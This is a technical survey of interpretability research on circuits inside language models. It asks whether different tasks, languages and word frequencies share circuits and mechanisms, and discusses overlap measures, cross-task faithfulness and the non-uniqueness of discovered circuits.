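Hanna and colleagues compared circuits to test an idea from neuroscience. Much research suggests that one network of brain regions handles the form of language, including grammar and word meaning, and that other regions handle reasoning and world knowledge. The corresponding abilities are called formal and functional linguistic competence. If language models were organised in the same way, circuits for formal tasks should overlap a lot with one another and very little with circuits for functional tasks.

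The formal tasks included subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks included the names and colours tasks, remembering which object is in which box, and naming a country's capital. The researchers used EAP-IG on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but scored connections instead of components. They added connections to each circuit until it reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance on the task. On average, this took between 0.4% and 4.75% of all connections.

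| Circuits compared | Median Jaccard index | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Circuit overlap gives little sign of a separate network for formal tasks, but cross-task faithfulness does separate formal tasks from the others. The faithfulness scores are low even between tasks in the same group, but when Hanna and colleagues clustered tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was even clearer when they used whole components or neurons as units. They suggest that formal tasks draw on a broad pool of mechanisms, not all of which are necessary for every task.

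The names, colours and boxes tasks all involve selecting something mentioned earlier. Their circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.27, which is high for this study, where even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country reached only 0.43. But the three tasks no longer formed a clear group when Hanna and colleagues measured cross-task faithfulness, as would be expected if the circuits share some steps, such as copying the answer, but use different methods to find it. The researchers also tested a task that only required repeating the last of four random tokens. Its circuit overlapped slightly more with these three, and with the circuit for categories such as "flower", than with the others, so copying may account for some of the similarity.

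The MLP blocks that appear in every circuit do not explain these patterns. Excluding the shared network of connections cut the circuits' size by at least half, but the median index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, and the same pairs of tasks remained the most similar.

### Arithmetic in numerals and words

Tasks might also have similar circuits just because their prompts look alike. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this by giving five models the same arithmetic problems in numerals and in words. They also asked the models to spell out expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" without calculating them. The circuits for calculating with numerals and with words were relatively similar, but those for calculating and spelling out the same expression were not. Circuit similarity therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols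 in the prompt.

Two other tasks required the models to pick out part of a structure. In one, they had to give the term to calculate first in an arithmetic expression, such as "2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5". In the other, they had to find the main word of the most deeply nested phrase in a short sentence, such as "students" in "many students study". Neither task's circuit could perform the other task well. This is evidence against a general mechanism for picking out part of a structure, though the two circuits could still share a selection step.

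The size of the circuits affected how well they transferred between tasks. Kisako and colleagues first used the top 2.5% of connections for every task, and some of the spelling circuits performed calculations reasonably well. When they instead used the smallest circuit that reproduced 85% of the model's performance on its own task, the spelling circuits in Qwen3-8B transferred less well. They suspect that the larger circuits included connections that spelling did not need.

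### The same task in English and Chinese

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the names task in English and Chinese. They recorded how often each attention head made a substantial contribution. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the names task and an unrelated task in English. Further patching showed that in both languages, mostly the same heads detected the repeated name, inhibited attention to it and copied the other name.

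The correlation of 0.48 suggests that some heads are active in many tasks, so not all of the similarity between the languages concerns selection. Sharma and colleagues' experiments with filter heads are more direct evidence of selection across languages, because a condition taken from a Hindi prompt worked in a Thai one.

Zhang and colleagues then chose a task where English and Chinese grammar differ. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", English requires "walked", but the Chinese verb does not change. In Qwen2-0.5B, a few heads copied the verb in both languages, and ablating them harmed performance in both. Two other heads promoted past-tense words and were often active in English but not in Chinese.

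The last few MLP blocks mattered mainly in English too. Ablating them reduced the share of English prompts on which the model ranked the right verb form above the wrong one from 97.4% to 47.4%, which is about chance. The share on which the right verb was the model's top answer fell from 58.1% to 17.7% in English, but only from 25.1% to 24.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure started lower and so had less room to fall, but the difference is still large.

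Zhang and colleagues interpret this as one shared circuit with extra parts for English. The extra parts perform a function that Chinese does not need, so this is not a case of multiple realisation.

### Why the numbers differ

Connections can overlap much less than the components they join. In the invented network described earlier, two circuits of 20 heads share 12 heads, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.43. Suppose that each circuit uses every connection between its heads. Each then has 190 connections, and the circuits share 66 of them:

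$$\frac{\binom{12}{2}}{2\binom{20}{2} - \binom{12}{2}} = \frac{66}{314} \approx 0.21$$

The index has halved although the circuits are the same. If each circuit uses only some of these connections, the overlap may be lower still. Measuring overlap by neuron can reduce it further, because two tasks may use different neurons in the same MLP block.

The unit of analysis explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results, because Hanna and colleagues still found low overlap for most pairs of tasks when they compared whole components. Their component circuits contained about a quarter of the model on average, whereas Li and Subramani's main results limit each prompt's circuit to 10%, which favours MLP blocks. But Li and Subramani also found substantial overlap in larger circuits, so the tasks and the way of combining prompts probably matter too. The discovery method certainly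 matters, since EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap less than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

An index well below 1 is also normal for a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, using the top 5% of connections, and reports mean indices from 0.30 to 0.66. By that rough standard, 0.43 for capitals and countries is high, and 0.27 for names, colours and boxes is only slightly below the range.

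Finally, Kisako and colleagues think that a few influential connections may support several tasks, so circuits that overlap little could still depend on each other's parts. The results are therefore compatible if nearly every task needs the same set of MLP blocks, while connections and neurons vary more between tasks.

### Changing one behaviour without damaging others

Li and Subramani conclude that intervening on circuits is not a precise way to control a model. Some methods for editing a fact change a whole weight matrix in an MLP block that other tasks may also need. Neurons are better targets but far from perfect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit eliminated accuracy on addition and reduced accuracy on the colour and science questions by 55–72%. Ablating another task's neuron circuit still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26–31%. For the names task, ablating the recurring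 neurons would not have removed the target behaviour.

Li and Subramani add that their results apply less directly to methods that change particular directions in a model's internal state rather than whole components. Two tasks may need the same MLP block but use different directions within it, similar to how the motion and colour judgements in recurrent networks depended on different combinations of the same units.

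Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models evaluating texts use a common set of components whether they answer with a rating or with "yes" or "no". The tasks included, for example, rating a review from 1 to 5 and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers call the shared components the latent evaluator, and they also found separate components for each answer format. A model may give inconsistent verdicts on the same text when the format changes. They propose correcting this in the format-specific components, which would leave the model's judgement intact.

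To find out whether the latent evaluator was specific to judgement, they ablated it and tested the models' knowledge. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions on clinical topics.

| Model | Components ablated | Intact accuracy | Without the evaluator | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP blocks | 78% | 48% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP blocks | 76% | 47% | 22.3% |
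| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 79% | 18% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP blocks | 88% | 85% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP blocks | 79% | 82% | 80.0% |

Feldhus and colleagues call the evaluator modular in every model except Gemma-3-12B, because ablating it harmed knowledge no more than ablating random components did. That is a lenient standard for a targeted edit, since ablating random components can do great damage. The effects also varied widely between random sets, with a standard deviation of 31.2 points across three sets in Qwen2.5-14B. In the two smallest models, removing the evaluator still lowered scores by about 30 points on questions unrelated to judging texts. Only the two largest models kept nearly all of their clinical knowledge.

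## When discovered circuits differ, do the computations differ?

The circuits discovered for two tasks can differ even when the network does the same computation in both. Suppose ten attention heads each add 1 to the right answer's lead, and a researcher accepts any set of heads that preserves at least half of that lead. Any five heads are enough, so there are 252 acceptable circuits of five heads, and for each one, the other five heads also form an acceptable circuit. If a discovery method picks one set of five for lists and the other five for coloured objects, the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 0, even though the network uses all ten heads on every prompt in both tasks.

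### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that fitted its activations.

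The researchers also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", and accept either. The researchers found 159 ways to match these two algorithms to the neurons, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so even this demanding test could not show which one the network used.

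The count of 85 exaggerates the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection. The conflict between the two algorithms is more serious. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* likewise reports that wider hidden layers lead to more equivalent circuits, and it finds only a weak relationship between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

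Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ greatly from these toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

### Two accurate circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. They used the names task, for which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the original circuit. Their method learns a switch for every connection in the model. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections.

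This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time when the researchers set all other connections to zero. The circuits had only 96 connections in common, a Jaccard index of 0.04. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, the circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Pairs of circuits for grammar tasks and for completing code documentation also overlapped by 11% or less.

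Chen and colleagues distinguish this from self-repair, in which other components compensate after an ablation. They argue that the alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally. They also prove that many such circuits exist if the effects of connections are roughly additive and the right answer scores clearly higher than the others, much as in the example of the ten heads.

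However, a circuit that works with everything else set to zero may work differently inside the intact model. Chen and colleagues' smallest circuit has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues analysed. Because its query and keys receive no input in this circuit, the head should attend about equally to every word and lower a name's logit each time the name occurs. The wrong name occurs twice and the right one once, so the right name would usually end up with the higher logit. If this explanation is correct, the circuit solves the task by counting names, whereas in the intact model the head's query and keys determine which word it suppresses.

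The amount of overlap also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used another discovery method to compare circuits that only had to favour the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every word. The lowest Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.06 under the looser standard and 0.34 under the stricter one. They attribute the higher figure to connections that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. But more circuits would also meet a looser standard, as happens with the ten heads.

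### Circuits for rare and common words

Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in computation. They used a copying task in which the model receives five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. In four conditions, each using a different frequency band, all the words in a sequence were about equally common in the model's training data. A control condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

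At first the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words contained more connections than circuits for common words. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, though in the largest model the overlap indices were only 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Connections that appeared in all five conditions made up 74% of a circuit in the smallest model but 27% in the largest. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits for the common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones.

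If the connections found only for rare words really were specialised, they should help mainly with rare words. To test this, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that appeared only in band $b$. They measured how much this improved accuracy on the same band ($\Delta_b$) and on each other condition $b'$ ($\Delta_{b\to b'}$). Transfer efficiency is the average improvement on the other conditions divided by the improvement on the original band:

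$$TE(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b}\Delta_{b\to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

A transfer efficiency of 1 means that the connections help equally in every band, and 0 means that on average they help only in their own. In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. The efficiency was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%, but that model was also poor at the task.

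Most of the apparent specialisation came from the search. Only 1–2% of the connections unique to a band appeared in all three searches on that band. ACDC removes connections one by one, so when several routes can do the same job, small differences between prompts can determine which route remains. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the full circuits were more accurate than the connections common to all five conditions, but the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of that gain.

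Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last token from a run with words from one frequency band into a run with words from another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the copied state's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two runs used the same band. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the state may already contain the chosen word, however the model found it.

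They did find one real effect of frequency. The models settled on common words about 61–72% of the way through their layers, but on rare words only after 78–90%. The same computation can therefore need more layers to produce an answer for some inputs than for others.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

These results depend on testing individual connections, which Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. Suppose a circuit includes a connection from head A to head B. Edge-level evaluation preserves that connection but corrupts what head A sends to components outside the circuit. The more common source-level evaluation preserves everything head A sends, including through connections the discovery method rejected.

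Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would not notice that the shared connections were insufficient, or that many different sets of additional connections could make up the shortfall. Comparisons of whole heads, such as the one between names and colours in GPT-2 Medium, have the same limitation.

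### Can the tests detect a real difference?

To validate their tests, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which one applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last word and give the word that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

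Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged only the memorised rule. The researchers then applied their original tests to these six models. Circuits from repeated searches on one rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least ones this distinct.

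In a repeat of the main analysis on subject-verb agreement, where the five Pythia models had to choose between "is" and "are", transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did better on the band they came from by a statistically reliable margin, which was just 1.9 points. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time.

The study covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. ACDC keeps or removes each connection at every position in the prompt at once, so circuits would still transfer between two bands that used the same connection at different positions. The researchers did not look for specialised features inside a component, and they note that competing mechanisms in ordinary language models might be harder to detect than the two rules in their small transformers. The copying task also requires only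 one rule, whatever the words are. The study is therefore good evidence that circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same, but it does not show that different mechanisms are rare.

### When circuits fail on variants of their own task

A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms and still have high faithfulness scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this with a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Only 2% of its connections were in neither of the separate circuits.

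The researchers then looked for similar differences within tasks. They created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the type of item, and found a circuit for each variant that contained 5% of the model's connections. Let $f(C_i, D_j)$ be the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure if

$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

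where $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ measure how much a circuit's score on its own variant varies with the choice of test prompts.

Of the 136 pairs of variants tested across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in seven. Circuit overlap hardly predicted these outcomes. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

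When the circuit for one variant fails on the other but not vice versa, the result is hard to interpret. One variant may need everything the other needs and more, the two may use partly different mechanisms, or one circuit may just be less complete. For example, in the largest Pythia model, the circuits for common words did worse on rare words than the circuits for rare words did on common words, although the other tests gave no sign of a separate mechanism.

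The seven two-way failures are better evidence. The table shows how far each circuit fell short of the other variant's own circuit, in percentage points of faithfulness.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Names; letters | 27.0 | 12.7 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names; letters | 14.2 | 10.1 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names; letters | 7.8 | 26.9 | 0.39 |
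| Llama-3.1-8B | Three people; two people and an extra sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First box; eighth box | 39.0 | 18.1 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Third box; eighth box | 53.8 | 12.1 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fourth box; eighth box | 30.1 | 5.9 | 0.48 |

Some of these failures are less convincing than others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the eighth box had a faithfulness of 96% on questions about the third box. This counts as a failure only because the third box's own circuit scored 108%, which is further from the full model's behaviour. The eighth box's circuit also failed on the fourth box, but its shortfall was only just above the threshold of 5.3 points.

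The threshold also doesn't account for how much a score would change if the researchers repeated the search, because they resampled the test prompts but kept each circuit fixed. In the study of word frequency, repeated searches hardly affected accuracy, but that study used a different discovery method and performance measure. Here, circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had a Jaccard index of 0.58, so even splitting the same prompts differently would produce noticeably different circuits.

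The change from names to letters is the strongest case, because it caused failures in both directions in all three models. A typical letter prompt is "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person", with the answer "Y". Letter prompts may require a slightly different function, since the answer always follows the word "Person", which the model can use as additional information about what to copy. If so, Bechtel and Mundale's objection applies even within what researchers treat as a single task.

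Two-way failure is therefore good evidence of different mechanisms only if the shortfalls are larger than those between repeated searches on the same variant. Low overlap is not enough to show that mechanisms differ. The largest Pythia model's circuits for different frequency bands had a lower overlap index than six of the seven pairs in the table. Even a clear two-way failure could come from two copies of one mechanism.

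The researchers also tried to detect different mechanisms without knowing which variant each prompt came from. They grouped prompts by which connections mattered most for each prompt, then found a circuit for each group. For all seven pairs in the table, the groups largely separated the two variants. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits also worked clearly better on different variants, compared with two pairs under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by connections was not consistently better than random grouping.

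### Families of prompts in the names task

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer. To explain why a head attends to a particular word, it divides the head's input into contributions from earlier components along specific directions, then removes the most influential ones until the head no longer attends to that word. The removed contributions are the signals that controlled the head, and the method then traces the attention of the heads that sent them.

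In the names task, these circuits formed distinct families. In GPT-2 Small, the families depended on the order of the names, as in "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" versus the same sentence starting with "John and Mary". In Pythia-160M, they depended on smaller changes in wording. The same heads received different signals in different families, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different mechanisms for identifying the right name. Across four languages, the models also reused components but often relied on language-specific signals.

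Different signals could also be different values passed through the same mechanism. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition signal in GPT-2 Small mainly encodes whether a mover head should avoid the first or the second name. Reversing the names would change the signal's value but not how the model uses it.

The other two studies of this task suggest that GPT-2 Small treats the two orders somewhat differently, but not that it has a separate mechanism for each. In the data-driven study, the circuit for prompts that begin with the wrong name scored 0.55 on the opposite order, close to the 0.59 of that order's own circuit. The reverse transfer failed, with the opposite order's circuit scoring 0.52 on prompts that begin with the wrong name, compared with 0.85 for their own circuit. Chen and colleagues also repeated their search without the three connections in their smallest circuit.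 They found accurate circuits when they searched on each order separately, but none with an accuracy above 80% when the prompts mixed both orders.

A more direct test would be to copy a signal from a prompt with one name order into a prompt with the other. If the signal means "avoid the first name" in both orders, the model should choose the wrong name. If the signals work differently in the two orders, the copied signal should have little effect or an unrelated one.

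## When tasks share components, do the components do the same work?

Two tasks can also depend on the same components without sharing a mechanism. Head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small matters for copying digits and for predicting the random-looking strings at the ends of some web addresses. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that ablating it hurt performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer. Circuits for the two tasks would probably both include head 10.2, but this would not show that it does the same thing in each. This caution matters most for circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, which overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks.

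### Reusing a part and reusing its operation

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain regions, most of which are active in many tasks. Penner-Wilger and Anderson (2013), in *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability*, distinguish a region's uses (the tasks it contributes to) from its working (the low-level operation it performs). Children who can tell which of their fingers someone has touched tend to do better at mathematics. To explain this, they propose that one neural circuit helps to represent both fingers and numbers, and that its working is the same in both uses, much as several programs can call one sorting routine. On this view, tasks differ mainly in how regions work together.

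The philosopher Daniel Burnston disagrees in iCog's *functional localisation*. The visual area MT is known for representing motion, but it also represents depth, even when nothing is moving. Burnston rejects the reply that MT performs a single computation on different inputs. He argues that no single model describes everything MT does, and that a description general enough to cover it all would fit almost any brain region.

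If a component has one working, a researcher who knows it should be able to predict what the component will do in an untested task. Burnston instead treats the component's known functions as only a first guess, because it might do something new.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the weights of attention heads into separate directions and found that even heads with one well-known role, such as the mover heads in the names task, combine several sub-functions. Two tasks could therefore share a head but use different directions within it, as with MLP blocks.

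### The same facts under different instructions

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) studies shared components in tasks that require a model to select different facts from the same text. Each prompt states whether A connects to B, whether B connects to C, and whether A connects directly to C. In one task, the model has to check whether the first two connections are both present, which makes a path from A to C through B. In the other, it has to check only the direct connection from A to C. If the path exists but the direct connection does not, the right answer is "yes" in the first task and "no" in the second.

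The researchers used five models from four families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each model they chose three attention heads, H1, H2 and H3, at increasing depths, and one later point in the residual stream, all at the last token. They then measured each site's influence and importance.

Influence is how much a later site changes when the researchers push an earlier head's output. They pushed the output of head $i$ by $\delta = 2$ standard deviations each way along the direction that separates the two instructions, and recorded the positions $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ of a later site $j$:

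$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Importance is how much the right answer's lead over the wrong one, $m$, falls when they replace a site's activation with its average:

$$P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

Each task has a list of six influence values, one for each pair of sites, and a list of four importance values. The angle between two tasks' corresponding lists measures how much the pattern of values differs. The angle is zero if the values keep the same proportions, even if they all double.

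Influence changed with the task. In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H3 was 0.011 when the model checked the path and 0.024 when it checked the direct connection, while its influence on the residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. The researchers compared influence with importance in the other four models, using 128 prompts per model. The influence pattern rotated further than the importance pattern in all four. The difference was 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B, where influence rotated by about 34 degrees and importance by 4. It was 14 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, 12 in Qwen3-14B and 0.8 in Falcon-H1-7B.

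This is weaker evidence than it seems that components keep their importance while changing what they affect. The residual stream is so much more important than any one head that it accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of every importance list. Suppose the residual stream has an importance of 10 in both tasks, one head has an importance of 1 only in the first task, and another has an importance of 1 only in the second. The lists (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) are just 8 degrees apart, although the two heads have swapped roles. Without the residual stream, the angle would be 90 degrees.

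When Mohapatra and Bassett left out the residual stream, influence rotated more than importance in Qwen and Llama but less in Gemma and Falcon-H1-7B. None of these differences was statistically reliable. The evidence that influence depends on the task is therefore stronger than the evidence that influence changes more than importance.

### Switching the task inside the model

The next experiment used a simpler pair of tasks. Each prompt contains the three facts, now numbered, and either the question "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. Gemma and Qwen answered all 1,024 prompts correctly.

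The researchers recorded the residual stream before layer 12, from the number in the question to the end of the prompt. They averaged the difference between the two questions over separate prompts on which both questions had the same answer, so that it would reflect the question and not the answer. They then added this average difference to the model's internal state for questions about Fact 1 and subtracted it for questions about Fact 2.

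After the edit, both models answered the other question. Their answers changed on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers and stayed the same on the other 512. Random edits of the same size never changed an answer.

To find out which fact a head responded to, the researchers changed one fact at a time and measured how much the head's output changed. The table gives the mean squared change when the written question was about Fact 1.

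| Head | Response to Fact 1, before and after the edit | Response to Fact 2, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The two facts almost exactly swapped places, as we would expect if each head performs one operation on whichever fact is relevant. The pattern of influence also moved towards that of an ordinary question about Fact 2, and the squared distance between the two patterns fell by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen.

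However, these heads may not select the fact. Restoring H2 or H3 to its unedited output reversed only 0.6–1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. Most other heads in the later layers switched facts too. The median head in the last third or so of the layers after the edit scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean a more complete switch. Once an earlier component has selected a fact, any later head that carries the answer will respond to that fact and not the other.

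Brain scans raise the same difficulty. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (de Wit and Matheson, 2022) describes an experiment in which people watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles. Responses in almost every region of the cortex shifted towards the target, so a shift alone could not identify which regions do the selecting.

### Predicting one head's response from another's

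Even if H2 and H3 only carry the selected fact, H2 might affect H3 differently in each task. To test this, the researchers nudged H2 along two directions and recorded the changes in its own output, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and in H3's output, $b_1$ and $b_2$. From these they calculated a response map:

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{b_k a_k^\top}{\lVert a_k\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying a change in H2 by $M$ predicts the change in H3. For each prompt, the researchers made one map with the task edit and one without it. They then replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt that differed by one fact, and predicted the change in H3.

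If H2 affected H3 in the same way in both tasks, the average of the two maps should predict about as well as the map for the current task. The current task's map had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average map's in Gemma and 5.0% lower in Qwen. Qwen's maps predicted poorly. Even the better one had 81% of the error of predicting no change in H3, compared with 18% in Gemma. The researchers also had to measure each map on the same prompt they used to test it, so the experiment does not show that they could predict responses to a new prompt.

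The same mechanism can produce different response maps, because a fixed nonlinear operation can respond differently to the same change depending on the context. Let $y = \max(0, x + c)$, where $c$ is a signal from the context and $x$ starts at 0. Raising $x$ by 1 raises $y$ by 1 if $c$ is 5, but leaves $y$ at 0 if $c$ is −5.

Mohapatra and Bassett found something similar within a single task. They trained Gemma and Qwen further on questions about connections, then asked whether two connections were both present. They made the same change to H2, which represents the presence of one connection, in prompts that differed only in whether the other connection was present. H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen when the other connection was present, which is when the first could affect the answer. When they compared the effect with that of random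 changes to H2, it remained in Gemma for only one of the two connections.

### One mechanism with a changing setting?

These results could mean that the model has one mechanism for reading a fact, with a setting that determines which fact it reads, or that the same heads form a different mechanism for each instruction. *Allocating structure to function* (Anderson and Finlay, 2014) describes a roundworm whose ASH neurons can make it either avoid something or gather with other worms, depending on whether a link to another pair of neurons is working. The ASH neurons could be doing the same thing in both cases while the larger mechanism around them changes.

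If one mechanism with a setting handles all three tasks, researchers who have measured it on Facts 1 and 2 should be able to predict how it will read Fact 3 without measuring new response maps. Damaging the reading operation should also impair all three tasks about equally. If each task has its own mechanism, the maps for Facts 1 and 2 would be little help in predicting how Fact 3 is read, and removing some directions within the shared heads might impair one task but not the others.

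For Facts 1 and 2, a changing setting seems more likely. The same edit worked whatever the facts were, and the heads' responses to the two facts were nearly mirror images. But these tasks differ only in a number, so they are among the most likely to share a mechanism. The researchers did not try to switch the model from checking the path to checking the direct connection. Those tasks may well use different operations, since only checking the path requires combining two facts. If so, they also have different functions, and the difference would not be multiple realisation. Mohapatra and Bassett propose testing response maps on new instructions and graphs, which would help to distinguish the two readings.

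Tasks may also share a core of components and each add some of their own. In their study of distracting sentences such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", Zheng and Shi searched for heads separately on different relations, then ranked the heads by how often they were found. Ablating the 80 most frequently found heads restored 1.35 times the lead that the distraction had removed, compared with 0.08 times for 80 rarely found heads. But when they excluded the heads found on a mixture of all relations, ablating the best remaining heads for each family of relations still restored 0.96 times the lost lead. These ablations show which heads matter, but not whether the shared heads do the same work for every relation.

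### Attention patterns and causal roles

Researchers often infer what a head does from where it attends. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium are active in the colours task but don't help with it, which shows that a head can be active without performing its usual function. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the inference more widely in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about 1 billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of the 64 specialised blocks in a layer.

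Besides the names task, Xu tested the models on completing a range of years, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. The city task resembles finding the colour of the cup. Xu used 118 prompts for the sequence task and 500 for each of the others. For each model and task, Xu picked groups of heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the main task-specific groups with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

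The table shows which group mattered most and how many percentage points of accuracy its ablation cost.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Attend to the previous token (82) | Attend to the wrong name (32) | Attend to the right name (18) |
| Years | Attend to the starting year (69) | Attend to the starting year (1, but a smaller lead) | Attend to the previous token (6) |
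| Sequences | Chosen for attention to the current item (38) | Attend to the current item (81) | Attend to the previous token (58) |
| Cities | Attend to the right city, without heads that mainly attend to the first token (16) | Attend to the previous token (32) | Attend to the previous token (38) |

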